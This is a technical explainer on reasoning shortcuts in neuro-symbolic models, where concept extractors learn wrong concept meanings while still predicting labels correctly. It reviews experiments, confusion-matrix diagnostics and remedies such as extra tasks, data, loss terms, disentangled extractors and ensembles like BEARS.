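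The threshold is less useful on large datasets because it applies to the joint probability of all the labels. With 1,000 independent examples, a probability of 0.999 for each label gives a joint probability of only 0.37. Crossing the threshold shows that a run has settled, but a run can also settle without crossing it.

The theorem does not cover the driving rule, because two of the vectors compatible with "stop", (1, 0) and (1, 1), differ in only one concept. If the extractor assigns probability 1 to the red light, its prediction for the pedestrian can change without affecting the label probability.

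### When training misses the only permitted reading

As on MNIST-Half, training can end at wrong concepts even when only the correct reading fits the data. Gao and Jiang demonstrated this with paired photographs of birds and cats, again labelled only with the number of cats. Each of 256 photographs appeared in one same-class pair and eight mixed pairs. The same-class pairs have a count of 0 or 2, which determines the class of both photographs, so only the correct reading fits all the data. The mixed pairs have a count of 1, which also fits the reverse reading.

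When the mixed pairs had a weight of 0.90 in the objective, all 96 runs labelled every training photograph correctly. At a weight of 0.98, 25 of the 96 runs labelled every photograph wrongly. These 25 runs also got the count wrong for every same-class pair, so their solutions are not reasoning shortcuts.

A much simpler reader shows why such a trap can exist. Suppose its only adjustable number is a, the probability that it labels any given photograph correctly. The probability of the correct count is then a² for a same-class pair and a² + (1 − a)² for a mixed pair. If the average log-likelihood weights mixed pairs by 0.98 and same-class pairs by 0.02, it is highest at a = 1 but has a second, lower peak at about a = 0.02. Gradient ascent reaches the lower peak from any starting value below about 0.49. With weights of 0.90 and 0.10, it reaches the lower peak only from starting values below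 about 0.44.

Zombori and colleagues found a similar failure with two examples that shared the same input. One permitted the answers A and B, the other A and C, so only A satisfied both. They deliberately started training from networks that favoured B and C. With three possible answers, training on the label likelihood still reached A. With ten, it missed A in six of 30 trials, and with a hundred, it missed A in all ten trials. Neither example permitted the additional answers, but they made A harder to reach.

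In both experiments the failure produces wrong labels, so checking label accuracy separately for each kind of example would reveal it. In the bird-and-cat task, the average accuracy could hide the failure if most of the examples are mixed pairs.

### Symmetry, architecture and optimisation

*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* distinguishes three influences on a model's concept errors: the symmetry of the rules permits certain errors, the architecture limits which of these can occur systematically, and optimisation determines which of the remaining errors the model learns.

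The paper begins by correcting the earlier symmetry account by Takemura, Inoue and Nishino. That account defines a symmetry as a relabelling of values, the same for every concept, that turns every solution of the constraints into another solution. This requires all concepts to have the same set of values, but in CLE4EVR an object's colour, shape, material and size have different sets of values.

The most direct way around this is to add dummy values until all the lists are equally long. For CLE4EVR, according to the calculation, no symmetry then connects 90.91 per cent of the pairs of solutions. Which pairs are affected depends on the order of the attributes in a configuration file, and that order has nothing to do with the rule. If each concept has its own relabelling instead, the figure falls to zero.

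The corrected account still leaves many shortcuts unexplained. Under the two-concept driving rule, the vectors compatible with "stop" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Flipping the values of either concept, or of both, turns at least one of these into (0, 0), so no such relabelling keeps all three compatible with "stop". Confusing red lights with pedestrians swaps the two concepts, which relabelling the values of each concept cannot express.

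#### Where trained models made mistakes

The paper then compares the symmetries with trained models. In ten runs for each task, a DeepProbLog-style model learned to predict either the sum or the product of two digits. Both digits went through the same network, and the training pairs were random. The test set contained 20 examples of each of the 100 possible pairs.

The paper counts every wrong pair of digits with the correct label as a shortcut. None of the 20,000 test predictions for sums was a shortcut, but 94 of the 20,000 predictions for products were. The true product was 0 in all 94 cases. A product stays 0 as long as one digit is still read as 0, so misreading the other digit leaves the label correct. For sums and nonzero products, two misreadings would have to offset each other to give the correct label.

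The objective has the same weakness. If the model gives the first digit a probability p of being 0 and the second a probability q, the probability of the product 0 is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

At p = 0.99, this is at least 0.99 whatever the second digit is, so the example hardly corrects the second reading.

Most of these 94 errors are better described as isolated misreadings than as learned shortcuts. When the data include all pairs, a model that reads each digit separately must preserve the product of each digit with itself, and only the correct reading does this. The models read both digits correctly in about 97 per cent of the test pairs for each task. The experiment therefore shows where labels fail to reveal occasional mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often a model learns a wrong meaning for a digit.

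#### Tests of the three influences

A repeat of the experiment used a separate network for each digit to test the effect of the architecture. Separate networks could relabel the two positions differently, which a shared network cannot. The products again gave errors of this kind only when the true product was 0, and this time there were 101. The sums gave one, in which the model read (2, 7) as (7, 2). The extra freedom made almost no difference to where the errors occurred.

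In another test, the digits in the multiplication rule were relabelled so that 7 behaved like 0. All 33 errors with a correct label then occurred at 7, so their location depends on the rule and not on the handwritten shape of a zero.

The evidence for selection by optimisation is weaker. The paper simulated independent misreadings at each model's own error rates, and 99.9 per cent of the simulated misreadings that still gave the correct label also occurred where the product was 0. The simulation produced 6.2 such errors per run, compared with 9.4 in the trained models, so the actual errors do not follow the simulation exactly. As the paper acknowledges, this difference does not establish that optimisation caused the excess.

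In a further experiment with CLE4EVR's rule and synthetic inputs, a symmetry connected all 20,223 errors that left the label correct. This was guaranteed because symmetries connect all the solutions of that rule. The result confirms the calculation but could not have shown which errors training is more likely to produce.

### How often training ends in a shortcut

The overview by Marconato and colleagues lists early reports on DeepProbLog and SATNet, which show that concepts can fail but not how often. Later experiments give failure rates across repeated runs. The figures for three-bit XOR and for digit addition with an unrestricted extractor come from the 2023 analysis by Marconato and colleagues.

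| Task and extractor | Optimal readings | Runs with wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sums or products of digits, shared reader | 1 | 0 of 20, apart from isolated misreadings |
| Two-bit XOR, shared reader | 2 | 11 of 20 |
| Bird and cat counts, 24 photographs | 9,216 | 93 of 96 |
| Three-bit XOR, unrestricted | 65,536 | 100% |
| Digit addition, unrestricted | about 5 × 10^78 | 83% to 100%, depending on the design |

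The rates rise with the number of optimal readings, but training does not select among them at random. In digit addition, a random choice would almost never give the intended concepts, yet about 17 per cent of the successful runs with the Semantic Loss found them. In the bird-and-cat task, a random choice would be entirely correct in one run out of 9,216, whereas 3 of the 96 actual runs were. A plausible explanation is that networks tend to give similar images the same concept, which favours the intended reading over most of the alternatives. This tendency does not prevent the flip in XOR, because the flip also gives similar images the same concept.

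The percentages for the two unrestricted tasks cover only successful runs. The rate among all attempts would be lower if many runs failed to learn the labels.

No one knows how often training leads to shortcuts in real applications. The cases the overview cites do not show how many other models learned the right concepts, and researchers chose many of the test tasks because they permit shortcuts. BDD-OIA comes closer to an application, but the predictors tested on it get too many actions wrong for their concept errors to count simply as shortcuts.

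A developer can estimate how often a particular system learns a shortcut by training it from many random seeds and checking the learned concepts against annotated examples. Even if none of ten independent runs ends in a shortcut, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The estimate applies only to the tested combination of data, network, pretraining and optimiser.

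## Find the cause in a trained model

Repeated runs show how often a system ends up with the wrong concepts, but not why. To find the cause, a developer has to check that the errors have the form of a reasoning shortcut and then retrain the model with one factor changed at a time. The procedure has four steps:

1. Confirm that the model gets almost all the labels right.
2. Compare the predicted concepts with the true ones on a small annotated sample.
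3. Arrange the results in a confusion matrix to see which concepts the model mistakes for which.
4. Change the knowledge, the data, the objective or the extractor while keeping the other three fixed, and see whether the concepts improve.

### The labels and the annotated sample

The first step covers the training data and new data with the same concept combinations. Each kind of example needs its own check. If the model was trained with the Semantic Loss, that loss should also be close to zero.

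The annotated sample can be small because a shortcut misreads a concept almost every time. Suppose a digit reader has learned the right value for every digit but misreads 5 per cent of images. The probability that it misreads at least four out of five images of a 7 is about 3 in 100,000, whereas a reader that has learned the wrong value for 7 will usually misread all five. Fifty images, five of each digit, are therefore enough to find a digit with the wrong value. An extractor that processes the whole scene could misread just one combination of concepts, so checking it requires about five images of every combination. That is 500 images for pairs of digits, and far too many to annotate for the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA.

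### A permutation and a collapse

Suppose a developer annotates 200 road scenes and the car's label is right in all of them. Each row of the confusion matrix is a true concept vector (red light, pedestrian), and each column is a predicted one. This is the matrix of an extractor that swaps red lights and pedestrians:

| True vector | Read as (0, 0) | Read as (1, 0) | Read as (0, 1) | Read as (1, 1) |
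|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

An extractor that reads every stopping scene as a lone red light has this matrix:

| True vector | Read as (0, 0) | Read as (1, 0) | Read as (0, 1) | Read as (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
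| (1, 1) | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The swap is a permutation because each row still has its own column. In the collapse, three rows share a column. Every error in both matrices replaces one stopping scene with another, so the labels are correct.

Concept accuracy alone doesn't show how much damage a shortcut has done. The permutation gets 50 per cent of the vectors right and the collapse gets 70 per cent, although only the collapse can no longer distinguish the three kinds of stopping scene. The collapsed extractor is right about pedestrians in 70 per cent of the scenes because most scenes have none, but its F1 score for pedestrians is zero.

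### The collapse measure and relabelling

Large confusion matrices are hard to read, so researchers also summarise them in single numbers. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, introduced rsbench, the collection of test tasks that includes countrss. The overview credits them with a measure called concept collapse,

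1 − p/m,

where m is the number of columns in the matrix and p is the number of columns with at least one entry. The collapse above scores 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The permutation scores 0, as would a perfect extractor, so a score of 0 does not show that the concepts are right. The measure is also sensitive to stray predictions. If the collapsed extractor recognised just one of the 40 lone pedestrians, a third column would have an entry and the score would fall to 0.25.

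In 2023, Marconato and colleagues published confusion matrices for the runs with the best label scores on MNIST-EvenOdd. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks both used only three values for all ten digits. Only two of the 36 readings that fit the training sums do this:

- 0 and 5 become 2; 1, 2, 6 and 7 become 4; 3, 4, 8 and 9 become 6.
- 0, 1, 5 and 6 become 3; 2, 3, 7 and 8 become 5; 4 and 9 become 7.

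If the two networks got every training sum right, each must have learned one of these. Their collapse score would be 0.7. The complete exchange, which swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6 and so on, also gets every digit wrong but scores 0.

According to the overview, some researchers rename the concepts after training by matching them to annotated examples. This fixes the permutation, because all 200 scenes are right once the developer swaps the two names. It cannot repair the collapse, because the column for (1, 0) contains 120 scenes of three kinds, and any name is right for at most 60 of them. For the three-value digit readers, renaming can correct at most three of the ten digits.

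Measuring accuracy both before and after the best renaming helps. Accuracy rises from 50 to 100 per cent for the permutation and stays at 70 per cent for the collapse. Reporting only the score after renaming would hide a permutation, which still matters if another system uses the original names.

### Errors that look like shortcuts

Low concept accuracy can have other causes, and the confusion matrix helps to tell them apart.

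| Cause | Training labels | Typical pattern | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning shortcut | Right | Whole rows move to vectors with the same label | Change one of the four factors |
| Underfitting | Often wrong | Scattered errors, many of which change the label | Train longer, or train the extractor on concept labels |
| Label noise | Wrong for some examples, unless the network memorises them | Errors concentrate near the faulty labels | Inspect examples that the model gets wrong |
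| Spurious feature | Right as long as the feature is present | A row splits according to the background | Compare the same concept on different backgrounds |

For example, a network that relies on wet roads to detect red lights will miss them on dry roads, whereas a network with a reasoning shortcut will mistake a pedestrian for a red light whether the road is wet or dry.

To measure how much of the error comes from poor recognition, a developer can train the same extractor directly on concept labels. Marconato and colleagues ran this control on BDD-OIA, whose 16,000 training frames have annotations for all 21 concepts. Their extractor took image features from a pretrained object detector as input. The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs. The last row shows a concept bottleneck model by Sawada and Nakamura, which also learns some concepts of its own.

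| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With an entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With concept labels and an entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Extractor trained on concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 70.8 | 62.1 |

With direct training, the extractor reached only 60.3 on the concepts. A shortcut can therefore account for at most about 21 of the 61 points that separate DeepProbLog from a perfect score. The other 40 must have other causes, such as weak image features, rare concepts or the faulty annotations for left turns.

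The action scores also do not fit a pure shortcut. They were worse when the extractor learned from the annotations, whereas under a pure shortcut correct concepts would predict the actions just as well. But the confusion matrices for DeepProbLog without concept labels show that, for some actions, it mapped all the true concept vectors to a single vector. The results on BDD-OIA therefore probably reflect concept collapse as well as recognition and annotation errors.

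Results on MNIST-EvenOdd are a less obvious case. Galván-López and colleagues tested soft grounding, an earlier method by Li and colleagues that searches for compatible digits guided only by the network's own predictions. It got 27.3 per cent of the digits and 5.1 per cent of the sums right, which they describe as a reasoning shortcut. But their test pairs combine an even and an odd digit, and no training pair does, so the 5.1 per cent does not show whether the networks had learned the training sums.

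The digit scores suggest that many of the ten runs had not reached an exact shortcut. With the usual 16 training pairs, an exact shortcut misreads all the even digits, all the odd digits or both. Each test pair has one even and one odd digit, so a run with an exact shortcut scores 0 or 50 per cent. A mixture of such runs with an average of 27 per cent would have a standard deviation of about 25 points. The published figure is 11.5, so many runs must have scored between 0 and 50 per cent.

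### What a single change can show

A shortcut usually depends on several factors. If the concepts improve after one change, that change was enough to remove the shortcut, but another might have worked too. For example, an extractor can swap the two digits in a sum only if the rule is symmetrical and the network processes the digits together, so changing either condition would help.

A factor may still be a cause even if changing it does not improve the concepts, because training can fail to reach the reading that the change was meant to favour. The number of examples, the training time and the random seeds should stay the same, so that only the change can explain a difference in the results.

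### Knowledge: add a second task

Adding a second task on the same images changes the knowledge but not the images or the extractor. Marconato and colleagues tested this on the digit pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). They trained models that read each digit separately to predict the sum, the product or both. The table gives F1 scores averaged over ten runs, first for the labels and then for the concepts.

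| Task | Readings left | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Product | 20 | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Both | 1 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

Twenty readings fit the products because 2 occurs only in 0 × 2, where it can have any of ten values, and because 1 and 3 can be swapped. (The paper counts eight because it allows only the values 0 to 3.) The confusion matrices show the same errors in the trained models. The Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks never read 2 correctly, and DeepProbLog misread every digit except 0. The wrong reading that fits the sums takes both 0 and 2 as 1, so it makes the product 0 × 2 equal 1 instead of 0 and fails when the model also has to predict products.

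The Semantic Loss gives the clearest result because it predicted the labels almost perfectly throughout and only its concepts changed. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks had not solved the addition task, so the second task may also have made training easier for them. The joint models also received twice as many labels, which could itself explain the improvement. A control could add a second label with no new information, such as whether the sum is odd. If the concepts stayed wrong with this label but improved with the product, the extra knowledge would be the reason for the improvement.

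For the driving task, a developer could also label each scene with what an ambulance would do in an emergency. If the car stops but the ambulance goes, there must be a red light and no pedestrian. If both stop, there must be a pedestrian, and there may or may not be a red light. The extra labels reduce the number of readings for an unrestricted extractor from 27 to 4, and the extractor detects every pedestrian under all 4. Marconato and colleagues warn that such labels take work to collect and that a natural task that removes every shortcut may be hard to find. Developers can count the remaining readings before collecting labels to see whether a proposed task is worth the effort.

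### Data: add a missing combination

In the 2023 experiments, disentangled extractors learned the right concepts on full digit addition but not on the 16 digit pairs of MNIST-EvenOdd. The two tasks differ almost only in their training data, but full addition had both more digit combinations and more examples (42,000 compared with 6,720), so the comparison can't show how much each of these mattered.

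A cleaner test would have two versions. The first would replace some of the 6,720 examples with 0 + 1, which rules out every shortcut. The second would replace them with 0 + 5, which leaves some shortcuts possible. Both versions add one new pair, so if only 0 + 1 corrected the concepts, greater variety alone could not explain the improvement.

Bortolotti and colleagues designed rsbench for experiments of this kind. All its tasks except BDD-OIA come with a program that generates new data, and the user controls the settings through a configuration file. MNMath, for example, asks for the results of several equations. With the equations y1 = 2·c1 + c2 and y2 = c3 + c4 and the digits 2, 2, 3 and 4, the answer is (6, 7), and the network still gets this answer if it reads 3 as 4 and 4 as 3. Adding an example with 3 and 4 in the first equation would expose the swap, because 2·3 + 4 is 10 and 2·4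 + 3 is 11.

MNLogic, another task in the collection, shows images of zeros and ones and asks whether they satisfy a logical formula. The user can change the formula and keep the same images to test the effect of the knowledge alone. SDD-OIA generates artificial traffic scenes, so a developer can add pedestrians at green lights without waiting for them to occur. BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA remain ambiguous under their standard rules even if the data contain every combination. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude from their own tests with rsbench that learning good concepts is far from solved, for both ordinary neural networks and neuro-symbolic models.

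#### Data that arrive in sequence

A model that learns one task after another may also get concepts wrong because it has forgotten them. To study continual learning, Marconato and colleagues used MNAdd-Seq, a sequence of nine addition tasks. The first task contains all digit pairs that sum to 0 or 1, the second those that sum to 2 or 3, and so on up to 16 and 17. Small digits no longer occur in the later tasks, and DeepProbLog soon forgets them.

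These errors are not reasoning shortcuts. Every task in the sequence adds some digit to itself, and the task's other sums connect all its digits to that one. A per-object reader that solves the task must therefore read all its digits correctly.

On the colour task from the same study, DeepProbLog did learn a shortcut. Retraining on stored examples helps reduce forgetting, but does not prevent this shortcut if those examples have only labels.

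Marconato and colleagues therefore proposed COOL, which adds concept labels for a few examples and trains the model to keep its earlier concept predictions. They report that it did better than existing methods on three test problems. Because COOL combines these two measures, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

### Objective: add a term for concepts or inputs

In their 2023 analysis, Marconato and colleagues also kept the MNIST-EvenOdd data and the per-object readers and changed only the loss. They added image reconstruction, an entropy term, concept labels for the digits 4 and 9, or a combination of these. The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs, again with labels first and concepts second.

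| Added terms | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Reconstruction, entropy | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
| Reconstruction, concept labels | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
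| Entropy, concept labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

In theory, labels for 4 and 9 leave only the correct reading possible, but used alone they made no difference to DeepProbLog or Logic Tensor Networks. DeepProbLog's confusion matrix shows that the model still misread 4 and 9, so it had not learned from the labels. For Logic Tensor Networks, the concept labels interfered with the rest of the training, and Marconato and colleagues reduced the labels' weight to 0.01. These results do not rule out the objective as a cause, because neither model reached the optimum of the new objective, which includes the concept labels.

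With the Semantic Loss, the network learned to read 4 and 9 but still misread other digits. Its concepts must therefore have broken the rule of addition, because only the correct reading fits the sums and both labels. The predicted labels stayed correct because the separate neural layer produced them. Marconato and colleagues suggest that a concept F1 below 95 typically indicates a shortcut, but this case shows that a low score is not enough to identify one.

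Entropy had its largest effect when combined with concept labels. Concept labels alone already leave only one reading, so entropy could not have removed more shortcuts. It probably helped training reach that reading by discouraging the model from using only a few digit values. Changing the objective in this experiment therefore affects both which readings are optimal and how easily training finds them.

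#### Prototypes

Prototype methods use a small number of concept labels in another way. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, averages the lists for a concept's labelled examples, and uses the average as that concept's prototype. It assigns a new image to a concept according to the image's distance from the prototypes. In 2025, Andolfi and Giunchiglia combined this approach with the Semantic Loss. In 2026, Galván-López and colleagues replaced the Semantic Loss with a stored list of compatible concept vectors. Their method, Soft-PNet, compares these vectors with the prototypes and trains the network towards the vectors that best match the image.

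They compared the methods over ten runs, using one labelled image per concept and altered copies they made of it. One task was to decide whether a small Sudoku board with handwritten digits from 1 to 4 was valid. Another, Kand-Logic, used patterns of coloured shapes. The table gives concept accuracy first, then label accuracy.

| Method | MNIST-EvenOdd, new pairs | Sudoku | Kand-Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
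| Soft grounding | 27.3 / 5.1 | 31.8 / 75.8 | not tested |
| Soft grounding, several candidates | 26.6 / 4.0 | 27.1 / 74.5 | not tested |
| Prototypes with the Semantic Loss | 85.4 / 73.8 | 98.8 / 91.2 | 91.5 / 83.8 |
| Soft-PNet | 96.4 / 93.0 | 98.6 / 89.8 | 90.3 / 81.6 |

Sudoku shows most clearly why the labelled images matter. Renaming the four digits never changes whether a board is valid, so the labels fit 24 readings equally well, and no further boards could exclude any of them. A random choice among the 24 would get a quarter of the digits right on average, which is close to the scores without prototypes. (Those networks also misjudged about a quarter of the boards, so they had not simply learned the digits under other names.)

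However, prototypes change too much at once to be a good test of the causes. The labelled images add a term to the objective, the distances replace the extractor's usual output layer, and early training on the labelled images gives the network a better starting point.

Galván-López and colleagues tested Soft-PNet on Sudoku, changing one part at a time. Digit accuracy fell from 98.6 to 90.0 per cent without the prototypes as a guide, and to 73.0 per cent with a single candidate vector instead of several. They describe the loss of the prototypes as the most damaging, but accuracy fell further with a single candidate. Even without the prototypes as a guide, Soft-PNet read far more digits correctly than soft grounding with several candidates, so the prototypes cannot explain the whole difference between the two methods.

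Prototypes also require that images of the same concept form recognisable groups. This is plausible for digits but less so for road scenes. According to the overview, neither prototypes nor ordinary concept labels prevented all the shortcuts on BDD-OIA, a road-scene dataset.

### Extractor: read each object separately

Marconato and colleagues compared unrestricted and disentangled extractors on XOR and digit addition, and only the unrestricted ones learned shortcuts. The data were complete, so missing combinations could not be the cause. The models also had to reach a likelihood of 0.95, which satisfies the first step of the procedure.

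In the XOR part of the experiment, the network received the true bits instead of images, so poor recognition could not explain its errors. It had three hidden units and read all three bits together. A linear layer served as the disentangled version.

In the addition part, the extractor for whole pairs took both images as one picture and had 32, 64 and 128 channels in its three convolutional layers. The reader for single digits had twice as many channels in each layer and learned from two digits in every training pair. Despite these differences, the best explanation for the pair extractor's shortcuts is that it had many more possible readings, and the XOR results support this. Repeating the test with the same number of channels in both networks would control for network size.

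### When nobody has labelled the concepts

A developer who has no concept labels can train several extractors and compare the concepts they predict. If two of them get every training label right but disagree about the concepts in a clear image from the same data, at least one has learned the wrong concepts. If they still get some labels wrong, the disagreement may only mean that they need more training.

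The overview describes BEARS, a 2024 method that trains a group of extractors with a loss term that pushes them to learn different shortcuts, along with an entropy term. BEARS averages the extractors' predictions and measures the entropy of the average. Suppose three of five extractors read a lone pedestrian as a red light and two read it correctly. The averaged probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two possibilities. If all five recognise green lights with certainty, the entropy for that concept is zero.

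High entropy can also mean that each extractor is unsure by itself, so it helps to compare this entropy with the average entropy of the individual extractors. Groups of 5 to 10 extractors were enough in the experiments the overview cites. NeSyDM, a more recent method, uses a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so it can represent several readings without assuming the concepts are independent.

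Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence than disagreement. All optimal extractors must agree on the training data if the task has no shortcuts, but they may also agree because they have learned the same shortcut. If five runs on the two-bit XOR task each have an even chance of learning the flip, all five will agree one time in 16, and half of those times they will agree on the flip. The risk is greater if training favours one shortcut. If each run has a 95 per cent chance of learning it, all five will learn it 77 per cent of the time. Shared image features or similar networks can bias training in this way. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the best runs of two different designs both used only three digit values, even though 34 of the 36 possible readings use more. Because BEARS pushes its extractors apart, their agreement is somewhat better evidence than agreement between ordinary runs, but it doesn't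 prove that the task has no shortcuts.

A developer can also test the model on new combinations with known labels. On MNIST-EvenOdd, this requires knowing only the sums. Every wrong reading makes mistakes when an even digit is paired with an odd one. If all 25 such pairs are equally common, the reader gets 52 per cent of their sums right when both chains have shifted by the same amount, and none when the shifts differ. The test cannot detect the flip in XOR, because the flip gives the right label for every combination.

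If some annotation is possible, BEARS can help decide which concepts to annotate first. According to the overview, annotating the concepts with the highest entropy corrected shortcuts with fewer labels than relying on the uncertainty of a single model, which is often confident about concepts it has got wrong.
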